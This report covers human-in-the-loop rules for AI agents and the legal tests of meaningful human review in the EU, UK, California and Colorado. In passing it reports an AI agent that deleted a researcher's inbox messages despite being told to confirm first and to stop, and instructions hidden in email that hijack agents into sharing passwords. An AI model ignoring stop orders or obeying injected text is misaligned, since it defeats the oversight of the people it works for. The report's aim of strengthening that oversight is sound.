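# Human-in-the-loop rules in organisations and liability for tasks delegated to AI agents

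## What human-in-the-loop rules are and what AI agents change

A human-in-the-loop rule requires a person to approve or make each decision before an AI system's output takes effect. Legislatures have written some of these rules, and employers, universities and government departments have written others for their own staff. Typical rules require a recruiter to look at a machine-ranked shortlist before anyone gets an interview, or a lawyer to read a machine-drafted clause before it goes to the other side. The phrase predates current AI systems. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces it to aviation, where the human is there to prevent harm, to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions, and to machine learning, where the human's responses become training data. Workplace rules combine prevention with authorisation, but a reviewer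 can do one without the other. For example, a manager who signs off a hundred recommendations an hour has authorised them all but may not have prevented any harm.

Human-in-the-loop rules developed around software that gives a person one thing to review, such as a risk score or a draft. AI agents carry out whole tasks, often with no obvious point at which a person could review the work. This makes four questions that organisations, courts and regulators already faced more pressing: what a person has to do for it to count as review, whether review catches mistakes, which tasks a review rule can sensibly cover, and who is liable when nobody reviewed the work.

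### What an AI agent does that a chatbot does not

As a working definition, an AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out a multi-step task by acting in other systems. In its 2026 guidance, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) notes that no consensus definition exists and relies instead on common features: some independent planning, decision-making and action over several steps, towards a goal that a user sets.

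An organiser with forty unread emails about a workshop can paste them into a chatbot and ask which date suits most people. The chatbot returns a date and perhaps a draft reply, and nothing outside the chat window changes until she uses the text. Or she can give an AI agent access to her inbox, her calendar and the room-booking site. The agent opens the messages, counts the preferences, finds a room of the right size, fills in the booking form and sends forty replies, with each step building on the one before.

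AI agents can act mostly because of the connections around the model. Engineers call these connections tools, and the model can use them to write to a file, change a database or make a payment. IMDA separates an AI agent's range of possible actions, which depends on its tools and permissions, from its autonomy, the degree to which it chooses its own steps. An AI agent that can only read the inbox has a small range of action however freely it plans. One that controls the organiser's browser can do nearly anything she could do with a mouse and keyboard. The distinction matters for rule-writing because an organisation can often remove a risk by taking away a tool, without needing a reviewer.

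Suppose the software gets the month wrong. A chatbot gives the organiser a wrong sentence, which she may notice. An AI agent can carry out its mistake, often before anyone can intervene, as University of Kansas' *AI Agents*, a June 2026 advisory for staff and students, points out. Here the agent has booked the room for the wrong day and emailed forty people the wrong date. The organiser can rebook the room but cannot unsend the emails. IMDA uses a similar pair of examples, a rescheduled meeting and a message to outsiders, to explain why reversibility should affect how much freedom an AI agent gets. Kansas also warns that instructions hidden in an email can take over an AI agent and make it download files or share passwords. The same email pasted into a chatbot without tools could spoil the answer, but the chatbot could not send anything.

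### In, on and over the loop

A human is in the loop when they must make or approve each decision before it takes effect. A human is on the loop when they watch the system as it runs and can step in, but do not approve each decision. A human is over the loop when they set the system's goals and limits and review its overall results.

With the organiser in the loop, the AI agent picks a room and drafts the replies, then waits for her approval before booking or sending anything. With the organiser on the loop, the agent books and sends while she follows a running log, and she can halt it or cancel a booking. With the organiser over the loop, she or her employer sets limits beforehand, such as a maximum room price and no weekend bookings, and nobody monitors the agent as it arranges this particular workshop. Once a month, somebody counts the wrong bookings and complaints and adjusts the limits.

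*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a human "in" the loop from a human "on" the loop by the person's causal role. With a human in the loop, the process produces no effective decision without that person's contribution. With a human on the loop, the process produces a decision by default, and the person can prevent, modify or override it. The practical test is therefore what happens if the person does nothing. If an agent's replies wait while the organiser is at lunch, she is in the loop, but if they go out anyway, she is at most on it.

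Veto windows are often confused with approval. Suppose the software holds each reply for ten minutes so that the organiser can stop it. Baum and Laux class this as a switch, because the reply goes out if the organiser does nothing. They class a compulsory click on "approve" as a gate, even when the person clicks without reading, because the categories describe the person's position in the process and not how well they review. Most of the legal argument is about a separate question, whether the click amounts to meaningful human review, meaning review by someone with the authority, information, training and time to reach a different result.

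*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) describes how each position tends to fail. Approving each decision is the strongest control but also the slowest, and approvers start rubber-stamping as volume rises. Monitoring is faster, but it depends on attention, which fades. Over-the-loop review can handle large numbers of decisions, but reviewers are late to notice harm to any one person. These are a textbook's generalisations, based largely on research into older kinds of automation, so they give reason to suspect the same failures with AI agents but do not measure them.

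The same person can hold different positions within one task. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene, though the driver may be able to adjust the braking settings in advance. The workshop divides up similarly. The AI agent might read and sort messages within preset limits, book refundable rooms while the organiser watches, and send nothing outside the organisation until she agrees. Whether the AI agent has a human in the loop therefore depends on the kind of step. Darapaneni and colleagues go further and call approval of every action impossible by construction once an AI agent plans and acts across a long task, so they would have people approve classes of action instead.

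The vocabulary is not settled. Shepherdson (2026), in *Part I* of a two-part article for compliance staff, observes that many people say "human-in-the-loop" for every form of oversight. He runs a company that teaches AI governance, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, but official documents also use the terms inconsistently. The 2020 *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* from Singapore's data protection commission (PDPC) treats "over the loop" and "on the loop" as the same thing. *Principles into Practice*, a military-ethics document, distinguishes them and gives the human over the loop less ability to intervene. The European Commission's ethics guidelines list "human-in-command" as their third approach. Baum and Laux count both limits set in advance and periodic review as ways of being on the loop.

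*A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) departs furthest from the usual meaning of "human-in-the-loop". It uses the term for systems in which the AI drives the decisions and people step in selectively, and uses "AI-in-the-loop" for those in which a person decides with the AI's help. Under that definition, a company could truthfully promise a human in the loop while most decisions went through unseen. Anyone reading such a promise in a contract or staff handbook therefore needs to know which decisions must wait for a person, and for whom.

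### How much of the task to hand over

The loop terms describe the person's place in the process. Organisations also have to decide how much of the work to give the software, and can usefully distinguish between assistance, delegation with approval points, and full delegation.

In assistance, a person does the task and the AI system supplies material, such as a draft reply that the organiser edits and sends herself. In delegation with approval points, the AI agent does the task but must stop at certain steps until a named person agrees. In wholesale delegation, the agent does the whole task and no person checks the result before it takes effect. The risks change as the software does more. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* attributes the risk of assistance to the person, who may misread the output or rely on it too heavily, and the risk of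 AI-driven work to the system's own wrong actions.

IMDA has a finer scale of four levels. At the lowest level, the AI agent proposes actions and a person reviews and approves each one, which is close to assistance. At the highest, the AI agent works without approval and a person may audit it afterwards, which is wholesale delegation. The two middle levels both require approval at certain points, but one has more of these points than the other. For example, one might require approval before any payment and the other only before payments above a set amount.

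Wholesale delegation can still have a human over the loop, since somebody may have set the limits and may read the log next month, but nobody checks each result before it takes effect. Live monitoring is a borderline case. It counts as checking if the organiser reads each reply during its ten-minute hold, but not if she leaves the log open in another window while she does her expenses.

Dayos, a company that sells AI automation software and uses it for its own IT requests, decides how much human involvement each type of request needs by scoring how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether human review at each step is realistic. According to IMDA's framework, about 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, go through with no engineer involved, though the employee who asked confirms the proposed fix and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another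 30 per cent, the AI agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer must sign off the repair. The agent does not handle the remaining 10 per cent, which includes security changes. Dayos chose these rules for its own systems, and the case study includes no error rates.

High volume can also lead organisations to stop reviewing each decision. The ride-hailing company Grab told the Singapore authorities that it made over 5,000 trip allocations a minute, too many for staff to review individually, and that a poor allocation rarely hurt anyone. PDPC classifies this as "human-out-of-the-loop". Grab also kept reviewing how the model performed, so in the terms used here it had people over the loop.

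### Tasks wanted for a result and tasks wanted for the person's own act

Some tasks can be done by anyone who gets the right result, while others depend on who does them. An organiser who needs a room with forty seats on a particular day can have a colleague, a temp or an AI agent book it. But a university sets an exam to find out what a particular student can do, and a vote is meant to express the choice of the person entitled to cast it.

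A simple way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the organisation would accept the same work from a competent stand-in. If it would, the task is wanted for its result, and the questions are how often the AI agent goes wrong, how serious its errors are, and who should check its work. If it would not, checking does not help, because the person has to do the task themselves. A student who reads and approves every answer an AI agent writes is in the loop in the strictest sense but has not sat the exam. Kansas lists this among the risks of AI agents, which can log into a learning system and complete assignments, making it hard for instructors to verify whose knowledge and effort the work reflects.

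A human-in-the-loop rule cannot settle what a task is for, and many tasks have mixed purposes or purposes the organisation has never stated. People attend meetings to vote, to answer questions, or just to hear the news. An employer that sets compulsory training presumably wants staff to know the material, but if it checks only the completion record, an AI agent can meet the requirement.

### "Agent" in software and in law

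Lawyers used the word "agent" before AI developers did. In law, an agent is a person or firm with authority to act for another, who can be bound by or liable for the agent's acts. A purchasing manager who signs an order within her authority binds her company, and an auctioneer binds the seller when the hammer falls.

An AI agent is neither a person nor a firm, so calling it an "agent" does not make it one in law. Everyday descriptions can confuse the two. Kansas defines AI agents as systems that take actions "on your behalf", which is very nearly how a lawyer would describe a legal agent. University of Minnesota's *Artificial Intelligence* guidance avoids that wording and describes autonomous systems that can act, plan, reason and call external functions. The organiser still can't disown the booking on the ground that the software isn't a legal agent, since the law has other ways of holding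 people to what their software does. The vendor, the company that supplies the AI system, is a firm and so can be a legal agent of the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Part of the litigation over hiring software concerns that possibility.

### Laws, policies and advice

A legislature, an employer or a lawyer can demand human review, and the consequences of ignoring the demand vary greatly depending on who made it.

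Some human-in-the-loop rules are law. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about people "based solely on automated processing". Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. An organisation cannot use an internal memo to excuse breaking such rules. Regulators can investigate and fine it, and the people affected can often complain or sue.

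A policy is a rule that an organisation makes for itself. The Kansas advisory tells staff not to let AI agents control active sessions in clinical, personnel, finance or research systems, and to stop an AI agent that starts making changes they did not intend. At Minnesota, the security team must review a vendor's system before it gets access to university data, and again whenever the product changes, including when the vendor moves to a new model version. The organisation itself deals with breaches, by withdrawing access or through its disciplinary process. Outsiders usually cannot enforce a policy unless a contract makes it binding, though they may cite it in a lawsuit as evidence that the organisation knew what care was needed. The organiser who connects an unapproved AI agent to her work inbox may well break a policy without breaking any law.

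Legal advice is a lawyer's judgement of how courts and regulators will treat a client's conduct, together with a recommendation. It isn't binding, and a client who ignores it faces whatever legal risk already existed. Cautious lawyers often recommend more than the law strictly demands because they cannot be sure where a court will draw the line. Much of what law firms publish is not advice in this sense. For example, *Introduction of a Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, an update from the Singapore firm WongPartnership, carries a notice that it is general information and that nobody should rely on it as legal advice. Government guidance such as IMDA's is official but carries no penalties of its own. However, organisations copy guidance and law-firm updates into their policies, which makes the recommendations binding on staff, so an employee can be disciplined for skipping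 a human review that no statute required.

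## When human review counts as meaningful

Laws word their definitions of human review differently largely because they use it for different purposes. Under the GDPR, the UK's version of it and California's privacy regulations, the special rules for automated decisions don't apply if a person is sufficiently involved. Colorado gives people a human review after the decision if they ask for one. California's new law on dismissals lets employers use a machine's output only if a person checks it, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight for as long as a system is in use.

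### "Solely" automated decisions in Europe

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives two examples, the automatic refusal of online credit and online recruitment without human intervention. An organisation may make such decisions only if it needs them for a contract with the person, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

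Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing but doesn't define "solely". Read literally, it would stop applying as soon as an employee clicked "approve". The EU's data protection regulators rejected that reading in their 2018 guidelines on automated decision-making. They require oversight that is "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. The guidelines don't bind courts, but they show how regulators will approach a complaint.

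The EU Court of Justice went further in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023 (Case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a woman's credit score, and the lender had refused her a loan. When she asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA told her the score and gave a general explanation but withheld the weightings as a trade secret. It argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The judges were also concerned that, if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the woman would be left without an explanation, because the lender would not know how the score was made and the agency would not have to tell her.

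An organisation therefore can't rely on a final human reviewer who nearly always follows the score. The judgment does not define how much reliance on the score is too much. It also concerned a score that one company produced for another, so it is less clear whether it applies to scores an employer produces for itself.

Shortlists raise a related problem. Suppose 500 people apply for a job and an AI agent passes 20 applications to a recruiter, who reads them all carefully. She has made a decision about those 20, but no person has looked at the other 480, so their rejections look solely automated under the regulators' guidelines.

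In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying that test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling (automated evaluation of a person's characteristics). The Act does not list what a reviewer must know or be able to do, but ministers can make regulations on which cases count as meaningful human involvement.

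The UK also changed what happens when human review is not meaningful. Organisations may generally make solely automated decisions if they inform people, let them make representations, and provide human intervention and a way to contest the result. Tighter limits still apply to decisions based on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. A sham review in the UK will therefore more often mean that the organisation failed to provide the required safeguards, whereas in the EU it can make the decision unlawful unless an exception applies.

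### California's privacy regulations

The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations use the same structure but specify what human involvement requires. They apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision "without human involvement". A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other information relevant to the decision, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

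All three conditions must hold. A loan officer who understands a credit score and can reverse a refusal doesn't count if she looks only at the score. If nobody meets the conditions, the business must give notice before using the system for significant decisions in areas such as employment, lending, housing, education and health care. It must also explain on request how it used the system and let people opt out, with some exceptions, such as when it offers an appeal to a human reviewer with authority to change the decision. Businesses already using such systems have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

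### Colorado: a review on request

Colorado has the most detailed definition. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), signed on 14 May, replaced the state's 2024 AI law. The legislature's summary page, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), lists 14 May as the effective date, but under the Act's terms only the rule-making powers and a few other provisions took effect that day. The rest takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to decisions made from that date.

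The Act covers consequential decisions in education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. It applies to an automated system if the output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. Unlike the GDPR, it applies whether or not a person was involved, so an employer whose recruiter reads every file is still covered if a ranking affected who got the job. The Act does not cover software that only summarises or organises information for a human reader, unless it produces a score, ranking or recommendation that materially influences the outcome.

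A covered organisation must tell people that it uses such a system. If the outcome is adverse, it has 30 days to describe the decision and the system's role in plain language and to explain the person's rights. The person can then ask for "meaningful human review and reconsideration". The Act defines the review as one by an individual whom the deployer designates and who meets five requirements:

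- The reviewer has authority to approve, modify or override the decision.
- The reviewer considers "relevant, available primary evidence". The Act doesn't define the phrase, but for a rejected job applicant it presumably means the application and any work sample, and not a score or machine-written summary of them. The word "available" suggests that the reviewer need not gather new evidence.
- The reviewer has had training in how to conduct the review. The Act sets no minimum hours or syllabus.
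- The reviewer "does not default to the system output".
- The reviewer has enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of input and the principal factors behind it. This does not extend to source code, model weights or other trade secrets.

Compliance with the ban on defaulting will be the hardest to prove or disprove. A reviewer may agree with the system nearly every time if the evidence supports it, but she can't accept its output by default and look further only when something seems obviously wrong. An investigator would probably look at how often reviewers overturn results and how long they take. Neither figure is conclusive, because reviewers should seldom overturn a very accurate system's results and the Act sets no minimum time per case. This report's working definition of meaningful review covers authority, information, training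 and time, and time is the only one that no test discussed here expressly includes.

Deployers will depend on vendors for much of the information. The Act calls vendors "developers" and requires them to describe known limitations and training data categories. They must also supply instructions for monitoring and, where applicable, for meaningful human review.

The right to review applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable", another phrase the Act leaves undefined. The 2024 law instead required human review on appeal if it was "technically feasible". An employer that rejects 100,000 applicants a year could easily review each rejection as a technical matter, but it might argue that the cost is unreasonable. If accepted, that argument would weaken the right most where employers automate most. The words "to the extent" support a narrower reading of the limit, under which a high-volume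 employer may simplify or stagger its reviews but not refuse them altogether. The attorney general must adopt rules implementing the section by 1 January 2027, and these may settle the point. The limit does not apply to the accompanying right to instructions for correcting wrong personal data.

The new Act also dropped the 2024 law's central duty, which required vendors and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Some secondary accounts still attribute that duty to the new Act, but the signed text does not contain it. Under the Act, a Colorado employer will therefore be able to let software reject someone without a human check, but it will break the Act if it ignores a request for review, conducts an inadequate review, or fails to give the required notices. Older discrimination law still applies to the rejection, and the Act bars deployers from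 using the software as an excuse.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, an organisation gets 60 days to fix a violation if the attorney general thinks a fix is possible, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The exemptions are broad. Insurers that follow the state's separate insurance rules count as compliant, the review duty applies to most health-care providers only as employers, and schools subject to federal student-records law can use their existing procedures.

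### California SB 947: "solely" and "primarily"

Governor Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026. CalMatters' legislative tracker, *SB 947* (2026), lists it as Chapter 859 of the 2026 statutes, and GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the final text. The law starts on 1 July 2027. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills*, a law-firm summary, gives the start date as January 2027, which is wrong for this law.

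SB 947 covers decisions to discipline or dismiss employees, with different rules depending on how far the employer relies on an automated system:

- An employer may not rely "solely" on the system.
- An employer that relies "primarily" on its output must direct a person to corroborate the decision. That person can use the data behind the output or other information such as personnel files, work product, manager evaluations or witness interviews. The employer must also give the employee a written notice.
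- An employer that relies on the output to a lesser degree has no duty to corroborate or give notice.

The boundary between primary and lesser reliance therefore matters most, but the law does not define it, as National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) points out. Suppose a warehouse system flags an employee for low productivity, and her supervisor reads two shift reports, talks to her and fires her. He would not have acted without the flag, but the reports and the conversation may have decided the outcome, so his reliance on the system could arguably be either primary or lesser.

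Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system to make a decision, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. So an employer with poor records will often find corroboration simpler than proving how much weight the supervisor gave a score. The burden clause has a drafting flaw, though. It applies once someone shows that the system was used for a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", but the legislature deleted "deactivation" elsewhere, and the rest of the law refers to discipline and termination. An employer could argue that the burden does not shift in dismissal cases, and a court would have to decide whether the wording was a mistake.

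Corroboration can be fairly undemanding. According to the California Legislature's analysis, an earlier version of the bill required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation" whenever the employer used a system to assist the decision. The final text allows the reviewer to check the same data the system used. National Law Review gives the example of a system that reads timecards and flags an employee as chronically absent. If the reviewer opens the employee's file and finds that she was on protected leave, the employer can't use the output. A reviewer who checked only the timecards would see that she had been absent and might confirm the flag.

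SB 947 does not require the reviewer to have training or authority over the final decision. But if the reviewer concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use that output to discipline or dismiss the employee, although it could still act on other evidence. The notice must also tell the employee that a person reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, so an employer that skipped the check would have to make a false written statement.

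The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. CalMatters' record of earlier drafts shows that legislators removed a provision letting workers sue themselves. A collective agreement can waive the law if it does so explicitly and provides its own protection from algorithmic management.

The law doesn't cover hiring. Newsom vetoed a broader 2025 bill that covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors. HR Dive quotes his objection that the bill imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even "the most innocuous tools". Job applicants in California can instead rely on the privacy regulations, which SB 947 leaves in force for the businesses they cover.

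It is unclear whether SB 947 covers some AI agents, because it defines an automated decision system by its "simplified output, including a score, classification, or recommendation". An agent might read an employee's messages and send her a written warning without displaying a score. The word "including" leaves room to treat the warning as output, but the definition fits scoring software better.

### Oversight in the EU's AI Act

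The AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight of high-risk systems between the provider and the deployer. These systems include software for filtering job applications, evaluating candidates and deciding on dismissals. Under Article 14, the provider, usually the vendor, must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and to stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

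Neither article generally requires a person to approve each decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. A deployer may not act on such a match until at least two people have separately verified it, with some exemptions for policing and border control.

An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 delayed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already subject to EU safety law. Until December 2027, Article 22 of the GDPR remains the main EU-wide rule on human involvement in hiring decisions.

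### The tests compared

The table lists the elements of each test. The GDPR entries on the reviewer come from the regulators' guidelines because the article itself does not address this.

| | GDPR Art. 22 | UK Act 2025 | EU AI Act Arts 14 and 26 | California privacy regulations | Colorado SB 26-189 | California SB 947 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Effect of review** | Takes the decision outside the article | Takes the decision outside the special rules | Meets a continuing duty | Takes the system outside the rules | Remedy on request after an adverse outcome | Condition of relying primarily on the output |
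| **Authority** | To change the decision | Not specified | To disregard, override or reverse the output | To make or change the decision | To approve, modify or override | None required, but an adverse finding blocks use of the output |
| **Evidence** | All relevant data | Not specified | Not specified case by case | Output plus other relevant information | Relevant, available primary evidence | Data behind the output, or other supporting information |
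| **Training** | Competence | Not specified | Competence and training | Must know how to interpret and use the output | Training in the review | Not specified |
| **Deference to the output** | No "token gesture" | Extent of profiling is a factor | Awareness of automation bias | Must analyse the output | Must not default to it | Must corroborate it |
| **Information about the system** | Not specified | Not specified | Capacities and limitations | Enough to interpret the output | Intended use, limitations, inputs, principal factors | Not specified |
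| **Limit** | Significant decisions only | Significant decisions only | High-risk systems only | Significant decisions only | "To the extent commercially reasonable" | Discipline and dismissal only |

An organisation subject to all of these laws could build one review process around Colorado's definition, which includes nearly everything the others specify about the reviewer. It would still have to run that process at different times, because Colorado allows it to wait for a request, whereas a California employer that relies primarily on a score to dismiss someone must corroborate the score before the dismissal.

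### Approving decisions and overseeing a system

Most of these tests concern a person reviewing a single decision. Baum and Laux argue that this differs in kind from overseeing a system. They define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared and in a position to monitor a system's operation and intervene where necessary, to substantially reduce its risks. One person can be both an approver ("in the loop") and an overseer ("on the loop"), but approving decisions does not make someone an overseer.

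A recruiter who approves rejections one at a time may review each one carefully and never notice that the software rejects nearly everyone with a career gap. Someone who reads the monthly totals could see the pattern and have the software changed without approving any individual rejection.

Baum and Laux argue that Article 22 of the GDPR, as worded, can be satisfied by someone who approves everything without thinking, because the test is whether a person was part of the decision. Article 14 of the AI Act instead requires oversight to be effective. They conclude that a well-run system with a human on the loop may protect people better than perfunctory review by a human in the loop.

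The argument has two weaknesses. First, part of the conclusion follows from Baum and Laux's definition of oversight as something done from outside the process, which excludes approval however well someone does it. Second, it compares good monitoring with bad approval. Good approval can stop a wrongful rejection before the applicant receives it, which monitoring often cannot do. The AI Act itself uses approval as a form of oversight in its rule on biometric matches. Baum and Laux's distinction is still useful to an organisation that has only approvers, because it shows that there may be nobody responsible for spotting patterns.

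They also warn that someone who runs a process every day gets used to it and may lose the distance needed to oversee it critically. Where a separate overseer for each decision is impractical, they suggest having other people review patterns and compliance, or designing the system to show reviewers where their judgement departs from an independent benchmark.

Their paper also distinguishes a reviewer who could have reached the same judgement without the system from one whose judgement depends on how the system presents the case. This distinction bears on Colorado's ban on defaulting to the system's output. A recruiter who reads the application before seeing the score can compare the score with her own judgement. If she sees a score of 31 out of 100 first, she may read the whole application as weak. Colorado does not require employers to hide the score, but hiding it until the reviewer has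 formed a view would be good evidence that she had not defaulted to it.

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) use the term, by analogy with greenwashing, for mentioning a human in the loop to make a system sound safe without disclosing what the person does or whether it helps. They argue that the phrase "human in the loop" is itself part of the problem because it mixes two kinds of loop. In a control loop, a person's instructions go back to the machine and change what it does. In everyday speech, someone is "in the loop" if a colleague copies them into an email, usually with no expectation that they will act. In that second sense, a company could say that a manager who receives a weekly list of automated rejections is in the loop.

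They also argue that rules limited to solely automated decisions give organisations an incentive to claim that a person took part, and the people affected may then learn very little about what that person did. They cite the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, which excluded systems in which a human played a role. They overstate the problem under the GDPR, because people can request their personal data however an organisation made its decision, and only the additional rights concerning automated decisions require the decision to be solely automated. The *SCHUFA* judgment also makes it harder to avoid those rules by adding a nominal human. But the incentive they describe is real, and California's privacy regulations create it too, since they exempt a business from the notice and opt-out duties if its staff meet the definition of human involvement.

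*Humanwashing* is a conceptual paper and does not measure how common the practice is. It advises asking, whenever someone claims a human in the loop, how that person affects decisions and what evidence there is of that effect. Under Colorado's rules and SB 947, investigators can ask similar questions, and the answers have legal consequences. It takes experiments to find out whether reviewers who meet the legal definitions actually catch errors.

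### Three reviewers

A recruiter has full authority to overturn rejections made by software, but she sees only each applicant's score and reviews 200 an hour, which leaves 18 seconds for each.

These decisions almost certainly count as solely automated in the EU, because the reviewer does not consider the relevant data and the score decides nearly every case. The result is probably the same in Britain, because the decisions rest so heavily on profiling. Her review also fails the California privacy test, since she analyses nothing beyond the output, so the employer must give applicants notice and the other protections. Once the AI Act's duties start, her authority would satisfy one part of Article 26, but the employer would struggle to show that she had the support she needed to oversee the system.

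Under Colorado law, her review falls well short of the statutory definition, but the employer doesn't need a compliant review until a rejected applicant asks for one. Subject to the dispute over what is commercially reasonable, it could lawfully keep her working at that speed if it gave the required notices and had a trained colleague read the full application of anyone who requested a review. If few applicants ask, most rejections will never receive a meaningful review. SB 947 does not apply to hiring, but if she approved written warnings to employees at the same rate, the employer would violate it by relying on the scores solely, or at best primarily without corroboration.

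An analyst reads the whole file, knows the software well and spends an hour on each case. She can comment on the software's decision but cannot overrule it.

She fails every test that specifies authority, namely those in the GDPR guidelines, California's privacy regulations, Colorado's law and the AI Act. The British Act does not mention authority, but it's hard to see how involvement could be meaningful if it cannot change the decision. Under SB 947, however, if the case concerns a dismissal and she concludes that the output is misleading, the law itself bars the employer from using it. To pass the other tests, her employer would have to change its procedure so that her comment counted, but it would not have to give her the final decision.

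If her comment goes to a manager who can overrule the software, he becomes the reviewer, and the tests apply to what he does with the file. Reading her comment and the documents behind it could well be enough under Colorado's definition. If he approves the software's recommendation without opening either, her hour of careful work does not make the review meaningful.

An auditor fully reviews a random 5 per cent of rejections before they go out and has the authority to change them, while the other 95 per cent go out without anyone seeing them.

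For the 95 per cent outside the sample, the decision is solely automated in the EU and the UK, and California's privacy regulations apply. In Colorado the employer complies if it also provides individual reviews on request, but it can't answer a request by pointing to the sample. If the decisions were dismissals under SB 947, the employer would break the law each time it dismissed an employee outside the sample on the output alone.

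The sample is much more useful as oversight. If the software rejects 1,000 people a week, 20 of them wrongly, the auditor who checks 50 rejections can expect to find one error, so about 19 people get no help from her that week. But if she recognises every error she sees, she has roughly a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one in the first week and a 98 per cent chance within four. She can then have the software corrected for everyone who applies later. That fits the AI Act's approach to monitoring a system, and a deployer could reasonably make it part of its oversight under Article 26, provided someone can also reverse individual results and stop the software when the sample reveals a serious fault.

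## How organisations write the requirement into their rules

The legal tests describe a person reviewing a decision about somebody. An AI agent that arranges a workshop takes dozens of smaller steps, most of which no statute mentions, so the organisation has to decide which of them should wait for a person's approval. Telling staff to "keep a human in the loop" leaves them to guess where the software should stop, and the software won't stop at all unless somebody configures it to.

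### What a working rule specifies

A usable rule states which actions need approval, who approves them, what that person sees, what the AI agent can access, what the system logs, who can stop the agent, and who answers for the result.

IMDA recommends requiring human approval before high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, and irreversible ones, such as payments. It also recommends approval when the AI agent does something unusual, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users can add their own approval points, for example for purchases above a set price. Payments are easy to define in software, but unusual behaviour is harder to define because somebody must first record what is normal.

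GitLab's *Agent tool governance* describes a test feature that turns such a list into settings on its platform, where software teams write and release code. An administrator decides for each tool whether the AI agent can use it freely, must ask first, or cannot use it. By default, the agent can freely use tools that only read information, but must ask before using tools that write or delete. When it must ask, the agent pauses, and the user gets a card with the tool's name, a description of the action, and buttons to approve or reject it. The documentation is inconsistent about these defaults, because according to another passage the agent can use a tool with no configured rule without asking, so it is safer to set a rule for every tool.

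IMDA warns that an AI agent may bypass or "forget" instructions given to the model, so settings like these are safer. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an AI agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and continued when she told it to stop.

The rule should name an approver who knows enough to tell when to refuse. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, argue that organisations have to designate and train people for oversight because it does not arise incidentally. The workshop organiser can judge the wording of an email, but whoever controls the budget should approve payments. The rule should also name a deputy so that bookings don't have to wait when the approver is on leave.

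The approver also needs a request she can understand. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a plain-language summary, a colour showing how easily the action could be undone, the reasons for the action, and buttons to approve, reject or edit it. If nobody answers, the AI agent should pause. If the request is instead approved automatically after, say, ten minutes, the approver has only a chance to veto the action.

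Many real prompts fall short of this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving AI agents and users' files, and in 31 of them the prompt had shown a command but not its effect. A request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it authorises all the code in the script. Tencent's coding assistant, one of IMDA's case studies, adds an explanation to complex commands, for example that a command will copy a database and leave the original unchanged.

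A rule should also define what a rejection means. With GitLab's feature, an AI agent may stop or try another way after a rejection. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, points out that trying another way can feel like overreach if the person objected to the purpose and not just the method. For example, if the organiser refuses to let the AI agent email the whole faculty, she probably doesn't want it to post the same message on the faculty noticeboard. The study also suggests that permission prompts should show whether an action is recoverable.

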